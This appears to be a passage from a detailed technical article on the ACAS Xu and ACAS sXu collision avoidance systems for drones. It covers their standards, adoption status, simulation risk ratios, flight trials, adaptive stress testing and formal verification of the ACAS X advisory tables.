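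The system can issue a vertical advisory, a horizontal advisory or both at once, which NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* calls a "blended" advisory. Turns are especially useful against several intruders. If one aircraft is above the drone and another is below, climbing and descending may both be unsafe, but a turn might avoid both aircraft. In simulations presented to the committees in 2020, horizontal advisories resolved some encounters that vertical ones could not.

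Before issuing any advisory, ACAS Xu alerts the remote pilot that the drone may not stay well clear of other aircraft. Bands on the display mark the directions and vertical rates to avoid, and the pilot chooses among the rest. An advisory instead specifies a manoeuvre. DO-365 distinguishes the last well-clear warning from the collision avoidance advisory, but ACAS Xu merges them into one event.

These earlier alerts include "corrective" alerts, which call for a manoeuvre to stay well clear. Charles Leeper of APL told the committees that one study had found about eight times as many of them as TCAS advisories. He cautioned that the two are not directly comparable because they serve different purposes.

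The standard covers en-route flight and by default gives no advisories below 1,000 feet. It does not implement DO-365's requirements for the *terminal area*, the airspace around an airport, where aircraft routinely fly closer together.

### Coordination and response

A separate standard, DO-382 (ED-264 in Europe), requires new collision avoidance systems not to degrade the performance of existing ones. ACAS Xu can coordinate only climbs and descents with a TCAS aircraft. Two ACAS Xu aircraft can also coordinate turns, using an additional table.

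To test whether horizontal coordination was worth including, the developers simulated 13 types of difficult encounter in which the aircraft followed only turn advisories. Coordination reduced total NMACs by 45.6 per cent. It increased them in two of the types, by an average of 15.9 per cent, although many of the NMACs in one of these occurred at unrealistically low airspeeds.

Either the remote pilot or the drone's own systems can carry out an advisory. A pilot sees it on a display in the ground control station, for which DO-365 sets the requirements. The 2020 comparisons kept the pilot delays of 5 and 3 seconds used for crewed aircraft. In the simulations, the delay outweighed the benefit of an agile drone's faster acceleration.

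### The standard and the research prototype

The 2016 neural networks approximate the score table of an early prototype of the horizontal logic, not the tables in DO-386, although papers usually call this prototype "ACAS Xu".

The prototype has seven state variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
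- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- *tau*, the time in seconds until vertical separation is lost
- the previous advisory

The table holds five scores for each state, one for COC and one for each of four turns (left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second). It has about 120 million states, so it holds about 600 million scores. At four bytes per score, the table takes up about 2.4 gigabytes.

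| | Research prototype | DO-386 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Collision avoidance | Staying well clear and collision avoidance |
| Output | COC or one of four turn rates | Alerts and bands, then a vertical rate, a target track angle or both |
| Vertical motion | Represented only by tau | Separate vertical logic |
| Intruders | One | Several |
| Position of the intruder | Given as an exact input | Estimated from transponder, ADS-B and radar data |
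| Coordination | None | Vertical and horizontal |

DO-386 still uses tables computed in advance. The size often quoted for ACAS Xu, over 2 gigabytes, is that of the prototype's table, and EUROCAE's published summary of the standard doesn't include a size for the final ones. The developers kept revising the logic after 2016, so the final tables differ from the prototype's in more than size.

An optional feature lets the software stretch or shrink the geometry of an encounter before it looks up the scores in the tables. For example, it could treat an intruder as if it were half as far away. A manufacturer could use this feature to make the system more or less sensitive without computing a new table. However, the standard's tests do not cover it, so the manufacturer would have to make its own safety case.

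Because of these differences, results about the networks may not hold for real equipment. For example, a proof that a network never outputs COC when an intruder is close and directly ahead covers only the network's own scores for a single intruder whose position is known exactly. It does not cover tracking errors, a second intruder or online costs, any of which could change the advisory in DO-386. For the same reason, a collision in a simulation of the networks does not show that the standardized system has a fault.

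The prototype still chooses advisories by score, the central step of ACAS X. It is far simpler to analyse than DO-386 because its whole decision is a function of seven numbers.

### Adoption by late 2026

For more than five years after DO-386 was published, the FAA had no technical standard order for ACAS Xu. A *technical standard order* (TSO) sets the minimum standard a type of equipment must meet for approval, but a manufacturer needs separate approval to install it on an aircraft. A December status report from the FAA (2025) listed DO-386 for inclusion in TSO-C211a, the revised order for detect-and-avoid systems. That order took effect on 26 February 2026, together with a new order for air-to-air radar, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

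RTCA and EUROCAE are working on a revision, DO-386A, that adds the missing terminal-area functions. Leeper explained at RTCA's *SC-147/WG-75 October 3, 2024 Plenary* (2024) that near an airport, the system would issue only vertical advisories and would alert within a narrower but longer region. The FAA plans to refer to the revision in another order, TSO-C211b.

In September 2025 the committees postponed delivery of DO-386A from the original date of June 2026 to December 2026, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). The delay is partly due to a shortage of staff and funds. The FAA office that manages ACAS X lacked the resources to update DO-386 with improvements from the rotorcraft version and would only describe the necessary changes, according to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025).

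Europe is also preparing its own detect-and-avoid standard. It will test equipment against performance requirements, whereas ACAS X standards check that equipment reproduces a specified algorithm. This could make it easier to approve a different kind of logic, if the manufacturer can show that it performs well enough. SC-147 and WG-75 are writing guidance on validating such systems, including those developed outside the two organisations, and expect to finish it in June 2027.

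A draft standard for transponder interrogators with a simple omnidirectional antenna may let smaller aircraft use ACAS Xu. TCAS uses a directional antenna, which takes up more room. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-355* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 10 August 2026.

Manufacturers have prepared products, but there is little sign of ACAS Xu in regular service. L3Harris (2021) described its ACAS X equipment as under development. SAE's *735C Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) defined how ACAS Xu units should connect to other avionics. In Unmanned Systems Technology's *Detect and Avoid Solutions & Software*, Sagetech advertises an ACAS-based detect-and-avoid system for drones over 55 pounds, but calls it "certifiable" rather than certified. Experimental versions have flown in trials, but no manufacturer appears to have announced that the FAA has approved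 an ACAS Xu unit, or that a drone carries one in routine operations.

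## ACAS sXu, the version for small drones

ACAS sXu adapts the table-based method of ACAS Xu to small drones, such as those used for delivery or inspection. These drones rarely have the payload capacity or electrical power for the equipment ACAS Xu relies on, which includes a transponder, an interrogating radio and often a radar. They fly slowly and close to the ground, and they may meet other small drones as well as crewed aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, APL and MITRE developed ACAS sXu for the FAA.

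Drone-to-drone encounters need different treatment because the aircraft are small. Two drones inspecting neighbouring power lines might pass 100 feet apart at the same height without much danger, but that pass would be an NMAC by the usual definition. A system that tried to prevent every such pass would keep interrupting useful flights.

### DO-396 and its scope

RTCA published the MOPS for ACAS sXu as DO-396 in December 2022. That edition was still current in April 2025, and EUROCAE had no equivalent, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

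According to *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025), the standard covers drones up to 25 feet in their largest dimension and sets no weight limit. The standard calls them "smaller" drones because US rules define "small" ones as weighing less than 55 pounds. In a trade database of 2,438 drone models, 1,725 had wingspans of 25 feet or less, and a 55-pound limit would have excluded 489 of those.

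The performance targets come from F3442, an ASTM International standard for low-flying drones. F3442 leaves the choice of algorithm open, as DO-365 does, while DO-396 prescribes one. F3442 and DO-396 both define "well clear" of a crewed aircraft as being at least 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet away vertically. For ACAS Xu, the corresponding distances are typically 4,000 and 450 feet. Riedel's comparison uses the 2023 edition of F3442; ASTM issued a newer edition in May 2025.

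The original 2020 edition required a risk ratio of 0.30 against crewed aircraft without ADS-B, so the system must prevent at least 70 per cent of NMACs. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) compared this requirement with how well the pilots of two crewed aircraft avoid each other by eye, and found it at least as safe.

F3442 applies below a ceiling that ranges from 400 to 1,200 feet above the ground, depending on the airspace. DO-396 lets drones fly higher but keeps them out of the airspace where they are most likely to meet airliners.

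### What changed from ACAS Xu

ACAS sXu keeps the two-module structure of ACAS Xu, but the manoeuvres, sensors and alerts differ:

| | ACAS Xu | ACAS sXu |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical rate in an ordinary climb or descend advisory | 1,000 feet per minute | 500 feet per minute |
| Turn rate | 3 degrees per second | 3 degrees per second |
| Time to build up to that turn rate | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| Expected delay before a first manoeuvre | 5 seconds | 1 second, if automatic |
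| Alerts | Well-clear alerts, then advisories | Advisories only |
| Own transponder | Required | Prohibited |
| Coordination with crewed aircraft | Yes | No |

Public summaries give these manoeuvres but not the state ranges of the score tables, so it is unclear how finely the developers divided distance or speed.

The shorter delay matters more than any other change in the manoeuvres. Ten seconds after a turn advisory, a drone that meets the ACAS Xu figures has turned about 10 degrees, compared with about 25 degrees for one that meets the ACAS sXu figures. The developers assumed an automatic response when they optimized the logic, although a remote pilot can also fly the advisories. EUROCONTROL puts a pilot's delay at 5 to 10 seconds for a first advisory and 3 to 5 seconds for later ones.

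A drone flying at 40 knots and a light aeroplane approaching head-on at 100 knots close at about 236 feet per second. If the drone's system waited until the aeroplane was 2,000 feet away, the two would be within 500 feet of each other about six seconds later. A pilot who took that long to react would have no time left to turn. The system therefore has to alert well before the aeroplane reaches the well-clear boundary, or respond automatically, and preferably both.

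Automation is also the reason ACAS sXu has only one type of alert. Unlike the well-clear alerts of ACAS Xu, this alert always specifies the manoeuvre, so an autopilot can carry it out. The system protects a larger volume around crewed aircraft and large drones than around other small drones, and it alerts earlier for them.

A drone climbing at 500 feet per minute takes 12 seconds to gain 100 feet, so turning is often a better way to avoid a collision. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) says both drone versions have horizontal advisories because of this kind of limited performance and the adoption of ADS-B. ACAS sXu adds an advisory to hold the present heading.

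### Sensors and computing on the ground

A drone with ACAS sXu must receive ADS-B on both frequencies that US aircraft use. Where it may meet aircraft that transmit nothing, it also needs a sensor that can detect them, such as radar. The design also allows for a radio link over which drones would send each other their positions, but the link was still undefined in April 2025.

According to Riedel, DO-396 allows every subsystem to be on board the drone, on the ground or split between the two. An operator could, for example, place a radar beside a delivery route, run the threat logic on a nearby computer and transmit only the manoeuvre to the drone. One installation might serve many drones that could not carry a radar themselves. This arrangement depends on a radio link, and the standard requires designers who choose it to deal with the loss of that link.

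### Avoidance by one aircraft only

DO-396 prohibits drones from carrying a transponder or broadcasting ADS-B. TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu therefore cannot detect them, and the drones always have to give way.

According to Riedel, the standard tries to ensure that only the drone reacts, because simulations have shown that two aircraft that manoeuvre without coordinating are at greater risk than a pair in which only one manoeuvres. Coordination would require more equipment and a more demanding standard. The standard assumes that the crewed aircraft's equipment cannot detect the drone and that its pilot cannot see something so small.

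The second assumption is the weaker one. Riedel warns that a bright strobe light could make a drone visible enough for a pilot to react, and that operational data must still confirm that pilots do not see these drones. The arrangement also removes a layer of protection, because the airliner's TCAS cannot compensate if the drone's sensors miss the approaching airliner.

### Terrain and obstacles

A drone near the ground may have no room to descend, so ACAS sXu always accounts for the drone's height above the ground. Operators can also supply data on surrounding terrain and obstacles. The software then represents a hill or a mast as a stationary aircraft and applies its existing logic for intruders.

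Riedel describes this as terrain awareness rather than terrain avoidance, because the developers did not optimize the algorithm for stationary objects. If a real aircraft and an obstacle require conflicting manoeuvres, the system gives priority to avoiding the aircraft. ICAO's guidance for crewed aircraft reverses this priority. DO-396 assumes that a small drone hitting the ground is less serious than one hitting an aircraft with people on board. That justification is harder to apply when the intruder is another small drone, since avoiding it may mean crashing into an occupied building.

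### A smaller near mid-air collision

The usual NMAC dimensions, 500 by 100 feet, come from a 1983 safety study of TCAS and largely reflect the size of the aircraft that were to carry TCAS. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues derived an equivalent for two small drones, the *smaller near mid-air collision* (sNMAC), in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020).

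They looked for the smallest cylinder in which no more than about one sNMAC in ten would be an actual collision. Aviation engineers have traditionally assumed that ratio for NMACs, although detailed calculations suggest the figure for crewed aircraft is lower. The researchers set the minimum horizontal distance at 50 feet, the combined wingspan of two 25-foot drones. They set the vertical minimum at 15 feet to account for the height of the larger drones and the extra height they take up when they bank.

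To test these dimensions, they drew random aircraft sizes and miss distances. They counted a collision when the horizontal miss distance was less than the average of the two wingspans and the vertical distance was less than the average of the two heights. For two drones with 10-foot wingspans, the horizontal limit would be 10 feet.

A cylinder of 50 by 15 feet met the one-in-ten target for a fleet of mostly small drones and for an even mix of sizes. For a fleet of mostly large drones, the cylinder had to be 50 by 20 feet or 75 by 15 feet. Most drone models in the database had wingspans of 15 feet or less, so the researchers considered the smallest cylinder realistic. However, the database does not record how many hours each model flies, and the market could shift towards larger drones.

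DO-396 uses a cylinder defined by 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, which has less than a six-hundredth of the volume of the usual one. Two drones approaching head-on at 87 knots each can close 100 feet in about a third of a second, so a simulator that updates once a second may miss the event. Weinert and colleagues recommend interpolating between updates.

Specialists set the one-in-ten target by judgement, and the researchers asked others to reassess it. DO-396 treats avoidance between small drones as an objective rather than a requirement. It sets no well-clear distance for these encounters, and its proposals for coordinating them are too general for a manufacturer to implement directly, according to Riedel.

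### Results from simulation and flight

The clearest published result is for an early version of ACAS sXu. Weinert and colleagues generated about 300,000 one-minute encounters between pairs of small drones in 15 US states and Puerto Rico. They based the flight paths on public map data to represent expected commercial work. The drones started between 100 and 400 feet above the ground and flew at 5 to 87 knots.

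Without collision avoidance, 76.8 per cent of the encounters included an ordinary NMAC, but 9.1 per cent, or roughly 27,000, included an sNMAC of 50 by 15 feet. Version 2 of ACAS sXu reduced the likelihood of an sNMAC by at least 95 per cent. Lincoln Laboratory partly confirmed the result with a second simulator.

The result shows that the method can work at this small scale, but it is limited evidence about the finished system. The developers kept changing the logic for another two years. The encounters did not include crewed aircraft and began below the altitudes that DO-396 is mainly for. The sampling was also uneven. Rhode Island contributed more encounters than California, and the share with an sNMAC ranged from 2.6 per cent in New Hampshire to 15.2 per cent in North Carolina.

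There is even less evidence from flight tests. In 2018 MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked the US communications regulator for permission to test a small Fortem radar that could track both drones and crewed aircraft. *Key UAS Detect-and-Avoid System Tested Successfully in N.Y.* (Lillian, 2018) reports that the first ACAS sXu flights took place that October at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York. *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018) reports that the system detected and avoided both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Both articles announce a successful demonstration, which is much weaker evidence than a count of encounters with measured miss distances.

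Hague writes in *Preventing Mid-Air Collisions Earns Drone Team Prestigious Award* that MITRE has independently assessed the safety of the ACAS X versions, but the article gives no figures for ACAS sXu.

### Take-up and alternatives

By late 2026, no manufacturer appears to have announced an approved ACAS sXu product, and there is little public evidence of routine use. According to Hague, the FAA still had to develop a policy for approving equipment after RTCA completed the standard. In Europe, EUROCONTROL reported in April 2025 that no authority had approved the system for operations. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced a study of whether ACAS sXu could work in the European Union and fit into U-space, the EU's framework for managing drone traffic.

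Operators have alternatives to ACAS sXu. In lower-risk airspace, European rules allow people to detect and avoid traffic themselves if they meet the performance requirements. Under F3442, a developer can also use its own algorithm and show in simulation that it achieves the required risk ratios. Many manufacturers have built proprietary systems, but EUROCONTROL cautions that their manoeuvres may be incompatible with those of TCAS or ACAS X.

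Some researchers are trying to solve the sensor problem instead. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) presents a camera-based system and argues that most existing avoidance logics depend on sensors that are hard to fit on small drones and give advisories too coarse for airspace crowded with drones. Mosaic ATM, working for the FAA with Virginia Tech and a wireless research centre, built a prototype that uses Remote ID, the identity and position signal that US rules require most drones to broadcast. Drones could then detect each other without an extra sensor, but the twelve-month project excluded encounters with crewed aircraft, which do not broadcast Remote ID.

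## How the tables were tested: simulation, flight trials and formal analysis

To learn how the ACAS X tables perform in realistic conditions, the developers simulated many encounters and flew several hundred. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and APL also checked the table for airliners point by point against advisories they had proved safe.

### The risk ratio and induced collisions

The main measure of safety in simulation is the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Engineers estimate it by the *Monte Carlo* method, using many random trials instead of an exact calculation. A simulator runs each encounter from an encounter model twice from the same starting situation, once without the system and once with it, and records whether an NMAC occurs each time.

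Purely random sampling wastes most of this effort, because few encounters come close to an NMAC. NASA generated several million encounters to test ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, and one set of 1,109,599 contained only 379 NMACs. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes *importance sampling* as a way to estimate how often such rare events occur. The program generates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in the model, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If an encounter has probability *p* in the model and the program generates it with probability *q*, its weight is *p*/*q*.

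Suppose 10 per cent of the encounters in a model are close passes and 90 per cent are wide passes. The engineers simulate 5,000 of each, so each type makes up half the sample. A close pass then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a wide pass a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| | Close passes | Wide passes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| NMACs without the system | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
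| NMACs with the system, unresolved | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| NMACs with the system, induced | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The risk ratio is (10 + 9)/200 = 0.095, so the system reduces NMACs by about 90 per cent. The remaining NMACs are either *unresolved*, meaning that they would have happened anyway and the system failed to prevent them, or *induced*, meaning that an advisory brought together aircraft that would have passed safely. Induced NMACs make up almost half of the remaining risk. Without the weights, the ratio would be 55/1,000 = 0.055, and induced NMACs would seem to make up only a tenth.

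A limit on the risk ratio restricts only the sum of unresolved and induced NMACs. The ratio of 0.30 that F3442 requires of small drones, for example, would allow a system to leave 20 per cent of NMACs unresolved and induce another 10 per cent. Some induced NMACs are hard to avoid, because the system has to act before the intruder's future path is certain. A climb that is sensible against a level intruder can become dangerous if the intruder starts to climb as well.

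The example also shows why these studies need so many encounters. Five simulated events are too few for a reliable estimate, because the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve.

### Simulation evidence for ACAS Xu

Much of the public simulation evidence for ACAS Xu concerns particular design choices rather than its overall risk ratio. For example, the 2020 study of horizontal coordination compared two versions of ACAS Xu, so it does not show how much safer a drone is with the system than without it.

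In a broader study, *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) ran simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to support the FAA's safety assessment of detect-and-avoid equipment. They calculated risk ratios for several classes of equipment under DO-365B, with sensors on the drone or on the ground, and set the test cases at the minimum performance the standard allows. NASA's DAIDALUS algorithm provided the avoidance guidance. The study gives no risk ratio for ACAS Xu because they left Class 3, in which ACAS Xu meets an intruder equipped with TCAS, for future work.

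Any such ratio depends heavily on how quickly the simulated pilot reacts. In its ACAS Xr simulations, NASA assumed delays totaling up to 19 seconds before the pilot responded to a first corrective alert. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover about 1.6 nautical miles in that time. To observe real responses, NASA put 16 active-duty drone pilots in a simulated ground control station with an ACAS Xu display. Each pilot flew four trials of about 45 minutes, responding manually to alerts and advisories while retired controllers managed the surrounding traffic. The simulation added realistic noise to the radar and ADS-B data.

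ACAS Xa has had a much larger public evaluation. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advisories, ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater than TCAS II's. TCAS II did better in one altitude band when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

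The EUROCONTROL study used a standard pilot model. Simulations that randomly vary sensor errors and pilot responses often give higher NMAC probabilities than conventional simulations, and the difference is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Small sensor errors can also change the outcome when two drones with ACAS Xu meet. Running each encounter once with a fixed delay may therefore make the system look safer than it is.

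### Flight trials from 2014 to 2026

NASA, the FAA, General Atomics and Honeywell tested an early version of ACAS Xu at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in November and December 2014. *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston and Baca, 2015) documents the series. The aircraft carrying the system was Ikhana, NASA's civilian version of the Predator B drone, with a 66-foot wingspan. The intruders were another Predator B and several crewed aircraft. The team flew 170 encounters in nine flights and collected more than 50 hours of data, according to Design World's *NASA, FAA, Industry Conduct Initial Sense-and-Avoid Test* (2015).

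In earlier tests of drone collision avoidance, engineers had added artificial offsets to the algorithm to keep the aircraft safely apart. The 2014 team removed these offsets and flew real conflicts. *Transforming Our Perception of Drones* (Miller, 2015) describes the procedure. The pilot on the ground saw the advisory first. If the pilot did nothing for a few seconds, the drone began the manoeuvre by itself, although the pilot could still override it. The system could advise a climb or descent if the intruder had a transponder or ADS-B, and it advised a turn if the intruder transmitted nothing.

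Ikhana's project manager told Miller that a failure to detect the other aircraft never forced the crew to abort an encounter. This is a participant's account of planned encounters and includes no miss distances. It is good evidence that the radar, software and flight controls worked together, but it is of little use for estimating the risk ratio. NASA also used the flight data to check its simulation models of radar and ADS-B.

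Further campaigns followed every summer from 2015 to 2017, according to NASA (2018). In the last, ACAS Xu Flight Test 2, crews flew 250 scripted encounters to test Run 3 of the software. *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Davies and Wu, 2018) analysed seven of these encounters, all between Ikhana and a small crewed aircraft. The drone's pilot followed the guidance in six of them, but in the seventh the drone flew straight on so that the researchers could observe the full sequence of alerts.

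The analysis found that in one head-on encounter, the display spent about 15 seconds marking every available heading as unsafe, and ACAS Xu gave no advisory to show the pilot which way to turn. Several other encounters were similar. DO-365 requires a system to keep offering a usable manoeuvre until an NMAC occurs. DAIDALUS, run on the same flight data, offered one throughout. Davies and Wu wrote that future versions of ACAS Xu should eliminate these gaps in guidance.

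The seventh encounter exposed another fault. The drone was flying east, and the intruder was due to pass 0.6 nautical miles to the north, on the drone's left. ACAS Xu advised a left turn of about 20 degrees, onto a heading that its own display marked as unsafe, although headings to the right appeared clear. It increased the left turn to 42 degrees, and about 42 seconds after the first advisory it reversed to a right turn of 48 degrees. DAIDALUS indicated a right turn the whole time.

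Davies and Wu suggested that the two directions may have had nearly equal costs at first. Because strengthening a turn has a lower cost than reversing it, the system would then keep strengthening the left turn until that manoeuvre was no longer practicable. They recommended further analysis to confirm this.

The same data also showed an advantage of the probabilistic approach. ADS-B reports altitude in coarse steps, so the intruder's estimated vertical rate fluctuated. DAIDALUS projects a straight path from the latest estimate, so its alerts repeatedly disappeared when the intruder briefly seemed to be moving away vertically, then returned. This did not happen with smoother GPS data for the intruder. ACAS Xu maintained its guidance even with the noisy data.

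AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) reports that the avionics manufacturer ACSS had joined General Atomics and Northrop Grumman in testing the software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *FAA, Industry, and Academia Partner on Flight Tests of Sense-and-Avoid Avionics System* describes flights led by Northrop Grumman at Mojave, California, as successful. ACSS's programme manager told Airport Technology that the company's flight tests had provided data to validate simulation models. In June 2018, Ikhana flew in US civil airspace without a chase aircraft to watch for traffic. NASA credited this flight largely to experience from the earlier campaigns.

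Trials near airports came much later, in flights reported in April 2026. Reliable Robotics staged encounters between its automated Cessna Caravan and other aircraft around Hollister Municipal Airport in California. Flying's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* names a Cessna 182 as an intruder and identifies the system as ACAS Xu. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that the algorithm behaved differently near the airport than en route. The FAA commissioned the flights to gather data while it completed its certification standards, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026).

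Flight tests can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a simulator, such as the effect of coarse altitude reports on DAIDALUS. A General Atomics engineer told Miller that using an operational drone had also made the team solve integration problems that would not have arisen on a crewed aircraft.

Flight trials include too few encounters to measure small probabilities. The 2014 and 2017 campaigns add up to 420 encounters. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters and none had ended in an NMAC, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent with the system in the worked example above. Test encounters are not a random sample, because crews choose the geometry in advance and often leave a safety margin. Simulation can cover millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to fly, but its results depend on the accuracy of its models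 of aircraft, sensors and pilots.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A risk ratio averages over all encounters and does not show why the remaining NMACs happen. Engineers can look for weaknesses by simulating severe encounters, for example with high vertical rates or late accelerations. Many of the failures they find this way may be too improbable to matter.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures that are likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X prototypes. A *reinforcement learning* algorithm, which learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward, controls the random events in the simulator and tries to cause an NMAC.

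*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the reward for stress-testing ACAS X. At each step, the algorithm receives the logarithm of the probability of the latest event. A run that ends without an NMAC receives an infinite penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to an NMAC has the highest total reward.

For example, suppose one path to an NMAC consists of three events with probability 0.2 each, and another consists of three events with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first path has a total probability of 0.008 and a reward of −4.8, while the second has a total probability of 0.005 and a reward of −5.3. The algorithm should therefore prefer the first path, even though the second begins with a more likely event.

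In the real simulator, the algorithm controls pilot responses and sensor errors indirectly, by choosing the starting values, or seeds, of the random number generators that produce them. Researchers applied this method to encounters with two or three aircraft to check that ACAS X was robust enough to replace TCAS. A successful search produces a complete encounter that the designers can replay and inspect.

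An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the algorithm tries only some of the possible encounters. Such a search doesn't guarantee how the system will perform, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* makes the same point about Monte Carlo estimates.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues sought such a guarantee for ACAS Xa. They worked with the ACAS X developers and analysed version 13 of the table, which advises only climbs, descents and limits on vertical rate. They asked in which situations a particular advisory is certain to prevent an NMAC. They could not prove that an NMAC never happens, because no advisory will help if two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close.

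They modelled the encounter as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as issuing a new advisory. In the model, the intruder keeps a constant velocity and the ownship does not turn. The pilot must accelerate towards the advised vertical rate at or above a set minimum, usually a quarter of gravity (*g*/4), but may climb or descend faster than advised.

For a climb advisory, the worst case is a pilot who does only the minimum. Let *v* be the ownship's initial vertical rate, *u* the advised rate and *a* the minimum acceleration. If the pilot responds at once, the height gained after *t* seconds is at least

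*z*(*t*) = *vt* + ½*at*² until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and

*z*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) after that.

The intruder is in the *safe region* if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this minimum path. Any stronger climb would only increase the vertical distance.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height, 5,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally after 9 seconds. If the ownship's pilot reacts immediately to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), the ownship gains at least 186 feet by then, so the advisory is safe. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the ownship gains only about 61 feet and an NMAC follows. To prevent this, the advisory would have to come when the aircraft are about 5,800 feet apart.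 The full model is stricter because it also allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

To prove that the regions are correct, the researchers used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems. They wrote the claim in *differential dynamic logic* in the form *p* → [*α*]*q*. Here *p* is the condition that the intruder starts in the safe region, *α* describes every permitted sequence of advisories and pilot responses, and *q* is the condition that there is no NMAC. The brackets mean that *q* must hold after every run of *α*. The proof therefore covers infinitely many flight paths, whereas a simulation tests one path at a time.

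The condition "at every future moment" works well in a proof but is awkward to check billions of times. The researchers therefore also described the edges of each region with explicit inequalities and proved the two descriptions equivalent. A computer could then check an advisory with simple arithmetic.

### Billions of counterexamples

The researchers compared these regions with the table's advice in all 648,591,384,375 states it covers. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory satisfied it. With a 3-second pilot delay, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of all states. With no delay, the share was 2.4 per cent.

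The calculation gives every state equal weight, however unlikely it is in flight, so neither figure is a probability of collision. In one counterexample, the ownship was climbing at 10,000 feet per minute while the two aircraft closed at almost 1,400 knots. The other 97.7 per cent of states included those in which no advisory passed the test, so not all of them were safe.

Many counterexamples were also harmless because ACAS X could correct its advice later. It often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, but the first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advisory forever. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent an NMAC. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending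 on the assumed pilot delays and accelerations. In the remaining states, later advisories might not be able to prevent an NMAC.

In one of these, both aircraft were descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically. The table advised the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent advisory available was 2,500 feet per minute, so strengthening the advice later would not have created enough separation. A series of climb advisories would have avoided the NMAC.

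The clearest fault found in the 2015 analysis was an induced near mid-air collision (NMAC), one that would not have happened without the advisory. The ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, the ownship would have been about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they met 22 seconds later. The table advised it not to climb. If the pilot had levelled off at once and received no further advisory, the aircraft would have passed 67 feet apart vertically.

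Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. In the 2016 paper, the researchers reported a similar case that the developers had already found by simulation and were correcting in a later version. The researchers also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them by issuing further advisories.

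They discussed with the developers three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. The designers could penalize unsafe advisories when they computed the table, apply the penalty during flight as an online cost, or add a separate check that would replace an unsafe advisory with a safe one. The first two would keep the existing structure, but the designers would still have to decide how large the penalty should be. The separate check would require an extra component but would provide the strongest guarantee, as long as the real encounter matched the assumptions of the proof.

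Those assumptions are restrictive because the model has no sensor errors, turns or second intruder. The comparison also ignores online costs and covers only the grid points. The system interpolates scores between those points, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without being best at any corner. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticized earlier analyses for severely restricting how the intruder could manoeuvre.

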